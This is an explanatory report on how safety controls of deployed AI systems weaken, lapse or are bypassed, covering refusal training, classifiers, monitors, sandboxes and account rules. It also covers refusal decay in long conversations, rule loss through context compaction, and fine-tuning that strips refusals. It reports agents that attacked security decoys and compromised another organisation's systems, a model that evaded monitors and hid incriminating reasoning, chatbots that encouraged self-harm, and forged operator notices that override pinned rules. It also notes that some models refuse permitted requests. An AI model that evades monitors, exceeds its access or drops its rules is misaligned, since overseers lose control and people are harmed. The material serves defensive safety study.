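# Harm from already-built AI systems whose safety controls stop working

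## What controls a finished AI system has and how they can stop working

A safety control on an AI system is anything that keeps the system from causing harm once people use it. Developers train some controls into the model itself. Others are separate programs that run around the model, and a few are people with the authority to refuse approval. Before release, a developer tests the model, usually with some of these controls in place, and decides that it is safe enough. The tests cover the system only as it was at that time. If a control later weakens, someone finds a way past it, or nobody keeps it running, the system can do things that never showed up in testing, even if the model has not changed.

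A finished AI system is one whose main development is over and which is in use, or deployed. A deployment is public when outside users have the system and internal when only the developer does. GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT), was deployed both ways. OpenAI's staff used it as a coding agent, meaning a model that takes actions with software tools over many steps, before its public release on September 3, 2026. Public and internal deployments can have quite different controls, and some of the best-documented failures of 2026 happened inside companies.

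### The controls that one harmful request meets

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to find an unknown flaw in a water company's network and write a program that exploits it. OpenAI's Astra is a good example because it was the first model the company placed at its "Critical" level for cyberattack ability, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the release, describes its safeguards at length.

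The first control on a request is the model's refusal training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests. The effect of this training is stored in the model's weights, the internal numbers that make it up, so changing what it refuses normally takes more training. OpenAI tested this layer in Astra with the surrounding safeguards off, using prompts that attacker programs had written to trick a model into helping. Astra refused 91.5% of the cybersecurity prompts, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The comparison somewhat favors Astra because the attacker programs had targeted earlier models, and Astra still failed to refuse about one prompt in twelve. OpenAI also trained a second, stricter refusal boundary into Astra, which the company can turn on for accounts it considers risky.

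The model also has instructions in its context, the text it can see while it works. A business that builds a product on Astra might instruct it to access only the company's own servers. Whoever runs the service can edit these instructions in minutes. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), which applies accident analysis from safety-critical engineering to AI, lists such edits among the things an operator can do to a system already in use. But nothing outside the model enforces the instructions, so they work only as far as the model follows them. For this reason, OpenAI tests whether users can override them. On its current test, Astra resisted 99.99% of the attempts.

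If the model starts to answer anyway, the next control is a guard classifier, a separate program that scores prompts or answers for danger and flags those above a threshold. OpenAI runs its classifiers in two stages. A fast classifier decides only whether a conversation touches on cybersecurity or on biology and chemistry. If it does, a slower reasoning model identifies the answer's risk category and blocks the most dangerous answers. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds a classifier that reads patterns in the model's internal activity and holds back the text during a second check. Those patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to retrain this classifier for each one. When a classifier flags a biology question to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a less capable model answers instead of the question being blocked, according to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

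To use an exploit it has written, an agent needs tools and a connection. Agents usually work in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to limit what they can reach. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), which covers an older coding model, lists sandboxing and configurable network access as protections in the product, separate from the model's training. An agent that cannot connect to the water company can write the attack but not launch it. This protection can fail because someone has to choose the network setting and can choose badly.

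Another control is a monitor, a person or program that watches what a system does and can raise an alarm or stop it. Astra's newest monitor looks for agents that go beyond what their users wanted, for instance by copying private data or deleting files, rather than for malicious users. It checks the agent's actions together with its chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out as it works, and can pause or end the conversation. The monitor runs alongside the work and does not hold back each step for checking, so harm can occur before it intervenes, as OpenAI acknowledges.

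When an agent is paused, a person may decide whether it continues. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), posted two days before the release, explains that users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex may get to review the action first. For software that connects to Astra directly, the task stops. User review is a sensible check on an agent that has misread its instructions, but it offers no protection against a user who wanted the attack. For internal use, OpenAI's monitor pages staff who can stop the job.

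Account rules apply to the person behind the requests. OpenAI may review, restrict or ban an account after repeated attempts to chain exploits together. The rules also loosen controls for people OpenAI has vetted. On test tasks that called for a demonstration exploit, Astra completed 2.4% under default settings and 92% under Daybreak Blue, an access programme for security professionals. Anthropic makes a similar distinction through product names. Its *System Card* (2026) states that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Account settings therefore provide much of the protection against strangers using dangerous abilities, and OpenAI's own list of threats includes the wrong people gaining access to trusted accounts.

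The last control is the developer's power to withdraw the system. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a US government order at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and announced the same day that it had to disable both for all customers. On June 30 the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quoted the company's news that the government had lifted the restriction and that access would start to return the next day. Withdrawal can be fast, at least where the developer runs the model on its own machines. The developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, because anyone may hold a copy. Barrett and colleagues point out that operators may also see that a system should go offline and still leave it on, because revenue or essential services have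 come to depend on it.

| Control | Where it sits | Who maintains it | Can it change after release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | In the model's weights | The developer; for open-weight models, anyone with a copy | Yes, mainly through further training |
| Instructions in the context | In the text the model works from | The developer and the business using the model | Yes, at once |
| Guard classifiers | Around the model | The developer or cloud provider | Yes, without retraining the model |
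| Limits on tools and network | In the computing environment | Whoever sets up the agent | Yes, at once |
| Monitors | Alongside the running system | The developer, sometimes the customer | Yes |
| Human approval | Between a proposed action and its execution | Users or staff | Yes, and habits can shift with no decision at all |
| Account rules | In the provider's account systems | The provider | Yes, account by account |
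| Power to withdraw | With whoever runs the servers | The developer | Yes, but it ends once copies of the weights are public |

Developers can filter training data so that a model never learns certain things. This safeguard is applied before the system is finished, and its advantage is that it leaves no separate mechanism for anyone to switch off later. Evidence on how well it works is mixed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, reports emerging signs that filtering can keep a model from learning complex scientific subjects but does much less against simpler tendencies such as toxic language.

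### Degrading, bypass and lapse

A control degrades when it weakens without anyone intending it, as brake pads wear down with use. It is bypassed when someone or something gets around it without disabling it. It lapses when someone switches it off, sets it up wrongly or stops maintaining it.

Degradation is probably the hardest of these failures to notice, because the control itself may stay the same while its surroundings change. Ziosi and colleagues describe how this affects monitoring. As models and their users change, signals that once identified dangerous behaviour become less accurate. People who act as controls can also become less reliable. Barrett and colleagues, drawing on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, describe organisations that grow complacent because nothing has gone wrong, and operators whose understanding of a system no longer matches it. Several such weaknesses can go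 unnoticed until one event exposes them together.

The categories overlap. A complacent organisation may take a year without incidents as proof that a rule is unnecessary, when it may only have been lucky. If it then drops the rule, the control has lapsed.

### Failing open and failing closed

A control fails open when it allows something it should block, and fails closed when it blocks something it should allow. Designers often have to choose which error they prefer.

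Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, with a content filter attached. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or cannot finish in time, the request goes through without it. The reply still carries the normal success code, and the only sign that the filter did not run is an error message in one field of the data. Letting requests through presumably keeps customers' products running during an outage, but a customer whose software does not check that field would not know the filter was off.

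Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, though it expected the block to annoy legitimate users. The classifier blocked so much because Anthropic had drawn its boundary very wide, not because it was broken. Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it. In the company's own tests, the August 7, 2026 update cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%.

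Controls can let harmful requests through or refuse harmless ones, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. SecureBio, an outside tester, measured both for OpenAI with the safeguards switched on. Of the requests that SecureBio thought a system should refuse, 33.8% got through GPT-5.6 Sol and 17.1% got through Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 1% of harmless requests, while Astra refused 4.7%. The figures for requests that got through overstate the danger somewhat, because answers that aren't refusals vary a lot in how risky they are, as SecureBio noted in its earlier assessment.

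### Controls that stopped, controls that never applied and controls left off

Harm follows a control failure, in the strict sense, only if the control worked and then stopped, as when an Azure filter goes down for an hour. Much of the available evidence comes from similar situations that don't meet this definition.

Some controls don't cover every use of a system. Microsoft's filter does not apply to audio models such as Whisper. OpenAI does not run its new misalignment monitor on Astra in Chat Completions, an older interface where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. On some requests through a newer interface, the monitor can send an alert but cannot pause anything, because it cannot join separate requests into one conversation. These gaps count as evidence even though no control has failed, because they expose people to much the same risk as a failed control does, and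 because a customer can lose a control after release by moving a task from a covered interface to an uncovered one.

Testers also deliberately leave controls off to find out what a model does without them. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from a hacking test called ExploitGym and added decoys, so that a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI makes clear that the 56% is not a failure rate for normal use. It does indicate how the model might act in a similar task if those safeguards lapsed, which is hard to learn any other way. Astra's zero also needs some caution, because six days after the release OpenAI added a note that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

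OpenAI designed that test after a real accident during internal use, the Hugging Face incident, in which agents working on ExploitGym compromised another organisation's systems. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. If so, the incident is useful evidence of what a capable agent can do without those safeguards, but poor evidence of how often they fail.

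### Why "finished" does not mean "fixed"

Before today's chatbots existed, *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) noted that developers might create a safe AI that later becomes unsafe. It therefore separated dangers that arise before deployment from those that arise after it.

That observation often applies to present-day systems, because developers keep changing them. By November 2026, the list of safety documents on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page included an October update to two smaller GPT-6 models and a card for a specialised GPT-6 Cyber. Customers change systems too. Microsoft lets them adjust how strict the Azure filter is, and customers with special approval can turn it off.

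A new model can weaken a control even when the control itself hasn't changed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, a newer model, is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, and that it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI also found Astra less likely to break safety restrictions overall, so it may well be the safer model. But a monitor that relies on the chain of thought gets less evidence of misbehavior from Astra than from GPT-5.6 Sol.

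New uses raise the same problem. On September 29, 2026, less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI extended the system card to cover "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. For these agents, refusal training and written instructions have to remain effective during work that has no natural end.

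## Safeguards that weaken during long conversations and long tasks

Refusal training and written instructions can both lose their effect as a session goes on. In a long conversation, a model may begin to grant requests that it refused at first, although its weights have not changed. In a long agent task, the software that runs the agent may delete an instruction to save space, after which the agent acts as if nobody had given it. Both are forms of degradation because nobody intends them, but they have different causes. Researchers can explain fairly precisely how instructions disappear, and fixing the problem takes little effort, but they know much less about why refusals weaken.

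### Refusals that give way to persistence

Developers mostly train refusals on short examples, each with one harmful prompt, one answer and a rating. Salmani and Lewis (2026) argue in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* that this leaves a gap, because real users can persist, rephrase and add new context over many messages. A model writes each reply from everything in its context, including its own earlier replies. If an earlier reply gave away part of what the user wanted, another helpful answer may fit the context better than a refusal would. Repeated requests also fill more of the context with the harmful goal.

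Salmani and Lewis measured the effect in three open-weight models using two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice that should come from a clinician and one for information about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request. Llama Guard 4, a guard classifier, labelled every reply safe or unsafe but did not block any.

In the short version of the experiment, both sides wrote two alternatives at every step, so each conversation branched into 2,048 paths by message 11. Going much further is impractical because the number of paths doubles with each message. For the long version, Salmani and Lewis therefore followed unbranched conversations to message 101, with 2,500 for each model and request. These message counts include both sides, so message 11 is the model's sixth reply and message 101 is its 51st.

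| Model | Request | Safe at 1st reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (Meta) | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (Meta) | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B (Google) | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B (Google) | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

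Safe answers fell from 85–100% at the first reply to 38–61% at the sixth and 15–44% at the 51st. Averaged over the six rows, the rate fell from 96% to 49% by the sixth reply and to about 30% by the 51st. Most of the drop came within the first six replies, a length that ordinary conversations easily reach. The simulated user was persistent but used no other special tricks.

Llama Guard rated a growing share of the simulated user's messages as safe in the later part of the conversations, while the model's replies kept getting worse, so the user was not simply becoming more aggressive. This is consistent with the accumulated history causing the decline but does not prove it, because a harmless-looking follow-up question can pursue the same goal. Salmani and Lewis state that their experiment does not isolate a cause.

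The direction of the results is more reliable than the exact percentages. All three models are small, and two requests cannot represent the full range of harmful requests. A single automatic judge did all the scoring, and Salmani and Lewis note that the adversarial text around a reply may influence its verdict. The conversations also continued after the first unsafe reply, so one early failure could lower the figures for every later reply. The models ran without the classifiers and monitors used in commercial products. The experiment shows what can happen to refusal training when it is the only control, as it normally is for anyone who runs an open-weight model at home.

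### More turns also mean more chances to fail

Long conversations would contain more safety failures than short ones even if a model's safeguards never weakened. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of breaking a safety rule in each reply, however long the conversation has lasted. Its chance of getting through 20 replies without breaking one is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so about 88% of 20-reply conversations would contain at least one failure.

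In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3 in simulated mental-health conversations. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote and played 50 patients, each with a life history, a psychological vulnerability and a plan for slowly raising the pressure over up to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 also judged each reply against a list of forbidden behaviours in the patient's profile, and the conversation stopped at the first breach. When the patients followed a fixed script, 87.3% of conversations ended in a breach, at turn 9.21 on average. When the patients adapted to each reply and pressed on any sign of softening, 88% ended in a breach, but the average fell to turn 4.64.

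If the risk of a breach were a constant 10% per turn, the first would come at about turn 7 on average. It came somewhat later with the scripted patients, as expected because their script opens with small talk, and much earlier with the adaptive patients. So the timing seems to depend more on what the user says than on how many turns have passed. A cleaner test of weakening would be to take a question from late in a conversation, ask it at the start of a new one, and compare the answers.

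The breaches were mostly mild. About half were absolute reassurances, such as telling an anxious person that they would definitely be fine, and around a fifth involved taking on the role of a therapist or case manager. These can still harm people with panic disorder or obsessive-compulsive disorder, for whom repeated reassurance tends to make the problem worse. But an 88% breach rate does not mean an 88% rate of dangerous advice. Cheng and colleagues recorded some language that condoned self-harm, but it was much rarer.

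Models also abandon correct answers in conversations where nobody asks for anything harmful. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, tested 17 models on multiple-choice medical questions. They first asked a model to choose between the right answer and one wrong answer, then offered the remaining wrong answers one at a time, asking the model each time whether to keep its answer or switch. A question counted as correct only if the model kept the right answer through every turn.

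On questions from the US medical licensing exam, the models' average score fell from 57.4% when all options were shown together to 41% when they were shown in sequence. GPT-5.2 lost less than one percentage point, while Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, fell from 70.2% to 5.9%. Two smaller Qwen 3 models also ended at about 6%, which looks more like a quirk in how that family responds to the stick-or-switch question than like gradual persuasion.

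A second test more closely resembles refusal. Guo and colleagues removed the right answer, so that the model had to answer "none of the above" and keep that answer as new wrong answers appeared. Even GPT-5.2 did so to the end on only 69.5% of the licensing-exam questions and 49% of a set of difficult real cases. Guo and colleagues report large drops from a single-question baseline, but the baseline column in their results repeats the accuracy scores from the first test, so the size of those drops is doubtful. The final rates are still informative because they don't depend on the baseline. A model seems to change its answer more easily when it can only reject wrong answers than when it can defend a right one.

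Some of the switching had little to do with the content of the suggestion. On the difficult cases, Qwen 3 32B abandoned "none of the above" 47% of the time whether the suggested answer was right or wrong, so it was probably just agreeing with the latest suggestion. GPT-5.2 switched to the right answer 93% of the time and to a wrong one 20% of the time, so it could usually distinguish right suggestions from wrong ones. These results don't measure safety refusals directly, but they make the proposed explanation for them more plausible.

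### OpenAI's admission and the Raine lawsuit

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 26, 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." A user who brings up suicide early in a conversation may get the number of a crisis line, as intended, yet much later in the same conversation may get a reply that the safeguards should have prevented. The post does not report how often this happened. It also describes a separate weakness, in which the classifier that should block dangerous replies underestimates how serious the content is.

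On the same day, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had died by suicide that April. The encyclopedia article *Raine v. OpenAI* lists among the parents' main allegations that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking and dissuaded him from telling them about it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists the legal claims as wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. It also reports an allegation that OpenAI used blocking technology against requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If that is true, part of the failure was a control missing from these conversations from the start, rather than one that weakened.

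These are allegations, and the case was still pending in December 2026. OpenAI's post is good evidence that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken over a long conversation. It refers to recent cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises but names none of them, so it is not evidence that the safeguards weakened in Adam Raine's conversations.

The lawsuit has since become part of a much larger group. In February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI and paused them until the court assigned a trial judge, according to *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026), from the legal news service MLex. By July there were about two dozen suits. The plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that the number could reach 50 or more, and Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, expected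 the litigation to last years. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 suits on December 1.

According to Focal News, OpenAI argues in the coordinated cases that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. If the court agrees, the stricter standards of product liability law would not apply to the company. The families reply that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to favour emotional intimacy over safety and that such choices are product defects. Neither argument depends on whether the safeguards weakened as conversations grew longer, so the court could decide the central legal question without settling whether they did.

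### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI published its first measurements two months later, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company had retrained GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, with help from more than 170 clinicians. In automated scoring on over 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the new version behaved as intended 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI also built a separate test from long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable on it.

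Those numbers are encouraging, but OpenAI wrote the tests and reported the scores. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o, though across the mental-health reviews the experts agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. The remaining failures still matter because so many people use ChatGPT. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

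Retraining does not help when the warning signs are in another conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced "safety summaries" to address this. A specially trained model writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, which ChatGPT can use later if a serious concern arises. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time. For single conversations, Salmani and Lewis recommend a similar system that would detect repeated attempts at the same harmful goal and add up the risk across messages.

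With its May updates, OpenAI reported that safe responses in long conversations rose by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. It did not give the starting rates, so the 50% rise could mean an increase from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The test must also differ from the one in October, because a score above 95% cannot rise by half. OpenAI had therefore found a set of long conversations in which its models were still doing considerably worse than the October figure suggested.

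The safety summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. So a model can carry safety information forward quite well when developers train it to look for that information. Most agent software uses summaries for a different purpose.

### How compaction removes an agent's instructions

Agents work for much longer than most chats last. When staff used a model built to work alone for very long periods, OpenAI saw unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had missed. Long runs also produce a lot of text, because every file an agent opens and every result it gets back goes into its context. The context has a size limit and costs money to process, so the harness, the software that feeds the model its context and carries out its actions, uses compaction, which replaces the older part of the context with a short summary, usually written by a model.

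Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, examined how compaction affects rules. For example, an AI office assistant may have a standing instruction never to send email outside the company. When someone asks it to forward a draft contract to an outside lawyer, it refuses. It then reads files until the harness compacts the history into a summary. The summary covers the state of the work but omits the rule, which was old and unrelated to the current task. When the same person repeats the request, the same model sends the contract.

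Chen defines decay as the increase in rule-breaking that compaction alone causes:

decay = v(M, [C(H); r]) − v(M, [H; r])

H is the history, which includes the rule, and C(H) is the same history after compaction. The forbidden request is r, and v is the probability that model M breaks the rule when it receives that request. Because the model and the request are the same in both cases, the difference isolates the effect of compaction. The studies of long conversations isolate the effect of length less cleanly, because the user's messages change along with it.

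The experiment used nine rules and seven models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. Chen ran each rule three times per model under each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes, or 189 per condition. A program, rather than another model, checked the agent's final action for the forbidden effect, such as an outside address in an email. The actions were simulated.

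No model broke a rule in any episode when it could see the full history. After one round of compaction, the violation rate was 30%. It was highest for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, at 59% each, while Gemini 3.5 Flash had 4% and GLM-5.1 had none. When Chen never stated the rule, the models took the forbidden action 47% of the time. That figure is high because most of these actions are ordinary for an office agent.

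DeepSeek's model did worse after compaction than when it had no rule at all, with violations in 16 of 27 episodes (59%) compared with 10 of 27 (37%). Chen suggests that the summary makes the forbidden task look like ordinary unfinished work. That may be right, but with so few episodes, chance could explain the difference.

### Where the 30% comes from

A violation takes two steps. The summary has to omit the rule, and the agent then has to do the forbidden thing. Chen took 81 compaction episodes and had three models judge whether the rule was still present in each summary. By majority vote it had survived in 18 and disappeared from 63. Agents committed no violations in the 18 episodes where it survived. Where it had disappeared, they committed violations 40% of the time. The overall rate follows from multiplying the two steps:

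63/81 × 40% = 78% × 40% ≈ 31%

That is about 25 violations in 81 episodes, close to the 30% in the main experiment. The 40% is not far below the 47% for agents that never had a rule, so an agent whose summary omits the rule behaves more or less as if the rule had never existed.

The count of 63 may be a little high. One of the three judges marked every summary as having lost the rule, so a summary was counted as losing it whenever either of the other two agreed. The more important result, that violations occurred only where the rule was missing, also held in a larger set of 405 episodes with a different judge.

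The effect depended heavily on the kind of rule. Five of the nine were company rules that a model could not guess, such as a spending limit or a requirement to write only in English. Compaction raised violations of these by 50 percentage points on average. The other four were basic safety norms, such as not deleting a production database and not disclosing a customer's social security number, and violations of these rose by 6 points on average. Models learn such norms in training and can still draw on them when the written rule is lost, but they know company rules only from the context.

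The headline figure therefore also depends on the mix of rules. Five rules at 50 points and four at 6 average about 30. A test of basic safety norms alone would have found very little. Chen thinks the problem has attracted so little notice because safety benchmarks mostly check the norms that persist. For a business, the rules that disappear may matter most, because they cover the dangers specific to its workplace.

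### The part played by the summariser

In the main experiment, GLM-5.1 broke no rules after ordinary compaction, possibly because it is unusually obedient. Chen tested this explanation, using only the company rules, by having one model write the summary and another act on it. The table shows the share of episodes that ended in a violation.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
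|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM broke the rules 7% of the time when working from its own summaries and 53% of the time when working from DeepSeek's, so its good record came from writing summaries that kept the rule. Chen concludes that the summariser, not the agent, causes the failures. That is slightly too strong, because DeepSeek broke the rules almost three times as often as Claude when both worked from DeepSeek's summaries. Some agents are evidently more cautious than others even without a rule. Each percentage is also based on only 15 episodes. Still, no agent in the table broke the rules more than 13% of the time with a GLM summary.

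Chen also tested whether the length of the text could explain the violations. GLM followed the rule every time in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). When Chen gave it a summary with the rule removed, it broke the rule in 60% of episodes, and when Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the rate returned to zero. This is strong evidence that deleting the rule causes the violations in this experiment, but weaker evidence that length is harmless, because 5,900 tokens is short for an agent that works all day. Chen cites concurrent work by Gamage, which found that models follow prohibitions less reliably as a conversation grows, even when the prohibitions are still in the context, so a long-running agent may face both problems.

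How often a rule disappears depends heavily on how the harness compacts. When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. The main experiment used a tight limit, so its 30% figure applies to aggressive compaction, and longer summaries would do better. Repeated compaction raised the violation rate, which reached 78% after four rounds, and an agent that runs for days may go through many more.

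Where the rule is written also matters. Many harnesses never compact the system message, the operator's instructions at the start. Rules placed there did not decay. For the same rules, the rise was 50 points when they came from a user's standing instruction, 45 when they came from a stored memory and 33 when they came from a tool's output. A person who tells an agent in the chat to ask before deleting anything is therefore relying on the least protected of the four sources.

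Chen also tried the scenario in software that developers use to build real agents. With a summarising component in LangGraph, DeepSeek's violation rate rose from 0% to 65%. With LangMem's official summariser, the rate was 95% for DeepSeek and 70% for GLM, whose own summaries had protected it before. A component of Microsoft's AutoGen keeps only the most recent messages, so it drops an early rule every time, and DeepSeek then broke the rule in all 20 runs. The requests were staged and the actions simulated, so these tests don't measure how often working agents lose an instruction and then receive a request that it would have forbidden. But they make it hard to dismiss the effect as a product of Chen's own test harness.

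### Putting the rule back

The fix, which Chen calls constraint pinning, is for the harness to store the rules separately, insert them word for word after every compaction, and check that they are still there. This brought violations back to 0% for all seven models. The pinned text took up about 47 tokens, less than half a percent of a 10,000-token history, and the fix required no retraining.

An agent could reach 0% by refusing everything, so Chen also gave three of the models requests that the rules allowed, such as emailing a colleague or buying something below the spending limit. The models completed 99% of these when the rule was pinned, but 90% when it was left in its ordinary place in the history, because they sometimes refused permitted requests. Restating the rule clearly near the request apparently helps a model recognize what the rule allows.

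Two simpler measures also help. An operator who controls the system message can put the rules there, which also gave 0% in Chen's tests. A harness can keep the oldest message when it compacts the conversation, which preserved the rule completely in a comparison where ordinary summaries led to 26% violations. Both measures depend on someone knowing in advance where the important rules will appear. Neither protects a rule that arrives halfway through a task, in a user's message or a policy document that the agent opens.

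Pinning can cover those rules only if the harness can recognise them as rules and quote them, so it can't protect a shared expectation that nobody has written down. Chen also found that someone who controls text the agent reads can deliberately cause the deletion, and that a forged notice from the operator sometimes overrides even a pinned rule. Still, pinning worked against accidental loss in every test, and a developer could add it to a finished system without changing the model. No comparable repair exists for refusals that weaken when a user persists, because that safeguard is in the model's weights, not in text that can be restored.

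## Safeguards lost when a released model is altered

Refusal training is stored in a model's weights and lasts only while they stay the same, but people often change the weights of released models. A software supplier might fine-tune a model (train it further on a smaller dataset) to write better clinical notes, and a hobbyist might compress one to fit on a laptop. Neither wants fewer refusals, so if refusals weaken, the control has degraded. Others remove refusals on purpose, and the control then lapses in their copy regardless of what the developer intended.

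Anyone can alter an open-weight model without asking the developer, whereas fine-tuning a closed model goes through the developer, who can inspect the training data and test the result.

### Why refusals go before abilities

A language model gets most of its knowledge and skill from pretraining, when it learns to predict an enormous amount of text. Refusal training comes late and uses far less data. It changes how the model responds when someone asks about explosives, for example, but does not delete what the model knows about them. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that refusal in the chat models they studied depended largely on one pattern of internal activity. When they suppressed that pattern, the models answered harmful requests and otherwise worked much as before.

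Two 2026 papers support this account. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* found that fine-tuning models that take sound as input suppressed their refusals but left their ability to detect harmful requests intact. *When Safety Routing Breaks* places the damage near the model's output, in a mechanism that steers harmful requests towards a refusal. If that is right, it also explains why safety is often recoverable, since further training only has to repair that mechanism.

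The usual fine-tuning objective does nothing to protect this mechanism. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = −average of log p(answer | question)

where p is the probability that the model gives to each answer in the new data. If the data contains no harmful requests and no refusals, a change that weakens refusals does not raise the loss, so nothing in the training counteracts it.

### Fine-tuning for a harmless purpose

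Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals even when the user doesn't intend it. According to *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), a 2024 study by He and colleagues found that harmless examples weaken safety when they resemble harmful ones in the model's internal representations. *Safety Offset Learning* takes harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses, pairs them with harmless answers, and examines when a model trained on these pairs also becomes more willing to answer harmful requests. A business annoyed by needless refusals might well assemble similar data.

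Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the training data has nothing to do with a dangerous subject. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on school maths problems caused a substantial loss of safety, though a smaller one than training on harmful examples did. The paper's proposed method, which tries to preserve the internal structure behind refusals, prevented much of the loss, but it can also make the model learn less. In a test with Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on the maths problems was 63.5% with the method and 72.5% with ordinary fine-tuning.

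The effect may matter particularly in medicine, where many developers build specialised models. In *JMedEthicBench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on 2,345 Japanese conversations, each designed to get the model to break medical ethics guidelines over three turns. Two other models scored every reply from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest). The median score across all models fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the third. Several medically specialised models fell below 4, while Claude Opus 4.1 stayed above 9.

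That contrast does not show that specialisation was the cause. The medical models ranged from 4 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and larger models were safer within every family Liu and colleagues examined. The medical models also did worse on a medical licensing exam than general models of similar size, so some may be weaker models overall. Language does not explain their poor results, because all six did even worse on safety in English.

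A better comparison uses two medical models, II-Medical, which their developer fine-tuned from the general model Qwen3. The average safety score was 5.60 for Qwen3-8B and 4.50 for its medical version, and 6.40 and 4.85 for the 32-billion-parameter pair. Size and starting point are the same within each pair, so the further training probably lowered the scores. The automatic judges differed from human scorers by about 1.5 points on a typical reply, which is as large as the gaps between the models, but random errors should mostly cancel out over thousands of conversations.

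Even these pairs cannot show that the medical content caused the loss. To test that, Liu and colleagues would have needed a third version of each Qwen3 model, given the same amount of training on another subject. Training on school maths can also weaken refusals, so the loss may come from further training of almost any kind. Liu and colleagues write only that their results suggest an effect of specialisation. For a hospital choosing a model, the cause may matter less than testing the fine-tuned version instead of relying on results for the original.

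### Deliberate removal

Someone who wants to remove a model's refusals can train it on examples of harmful requests being answered, or interfere directly with the internal activity behind refusals. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering, two of them harmless fine-tuning, on 21 open-weight models. Answers to harmful requests were scored from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. For each combination of model and method, the researchers tested 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth.

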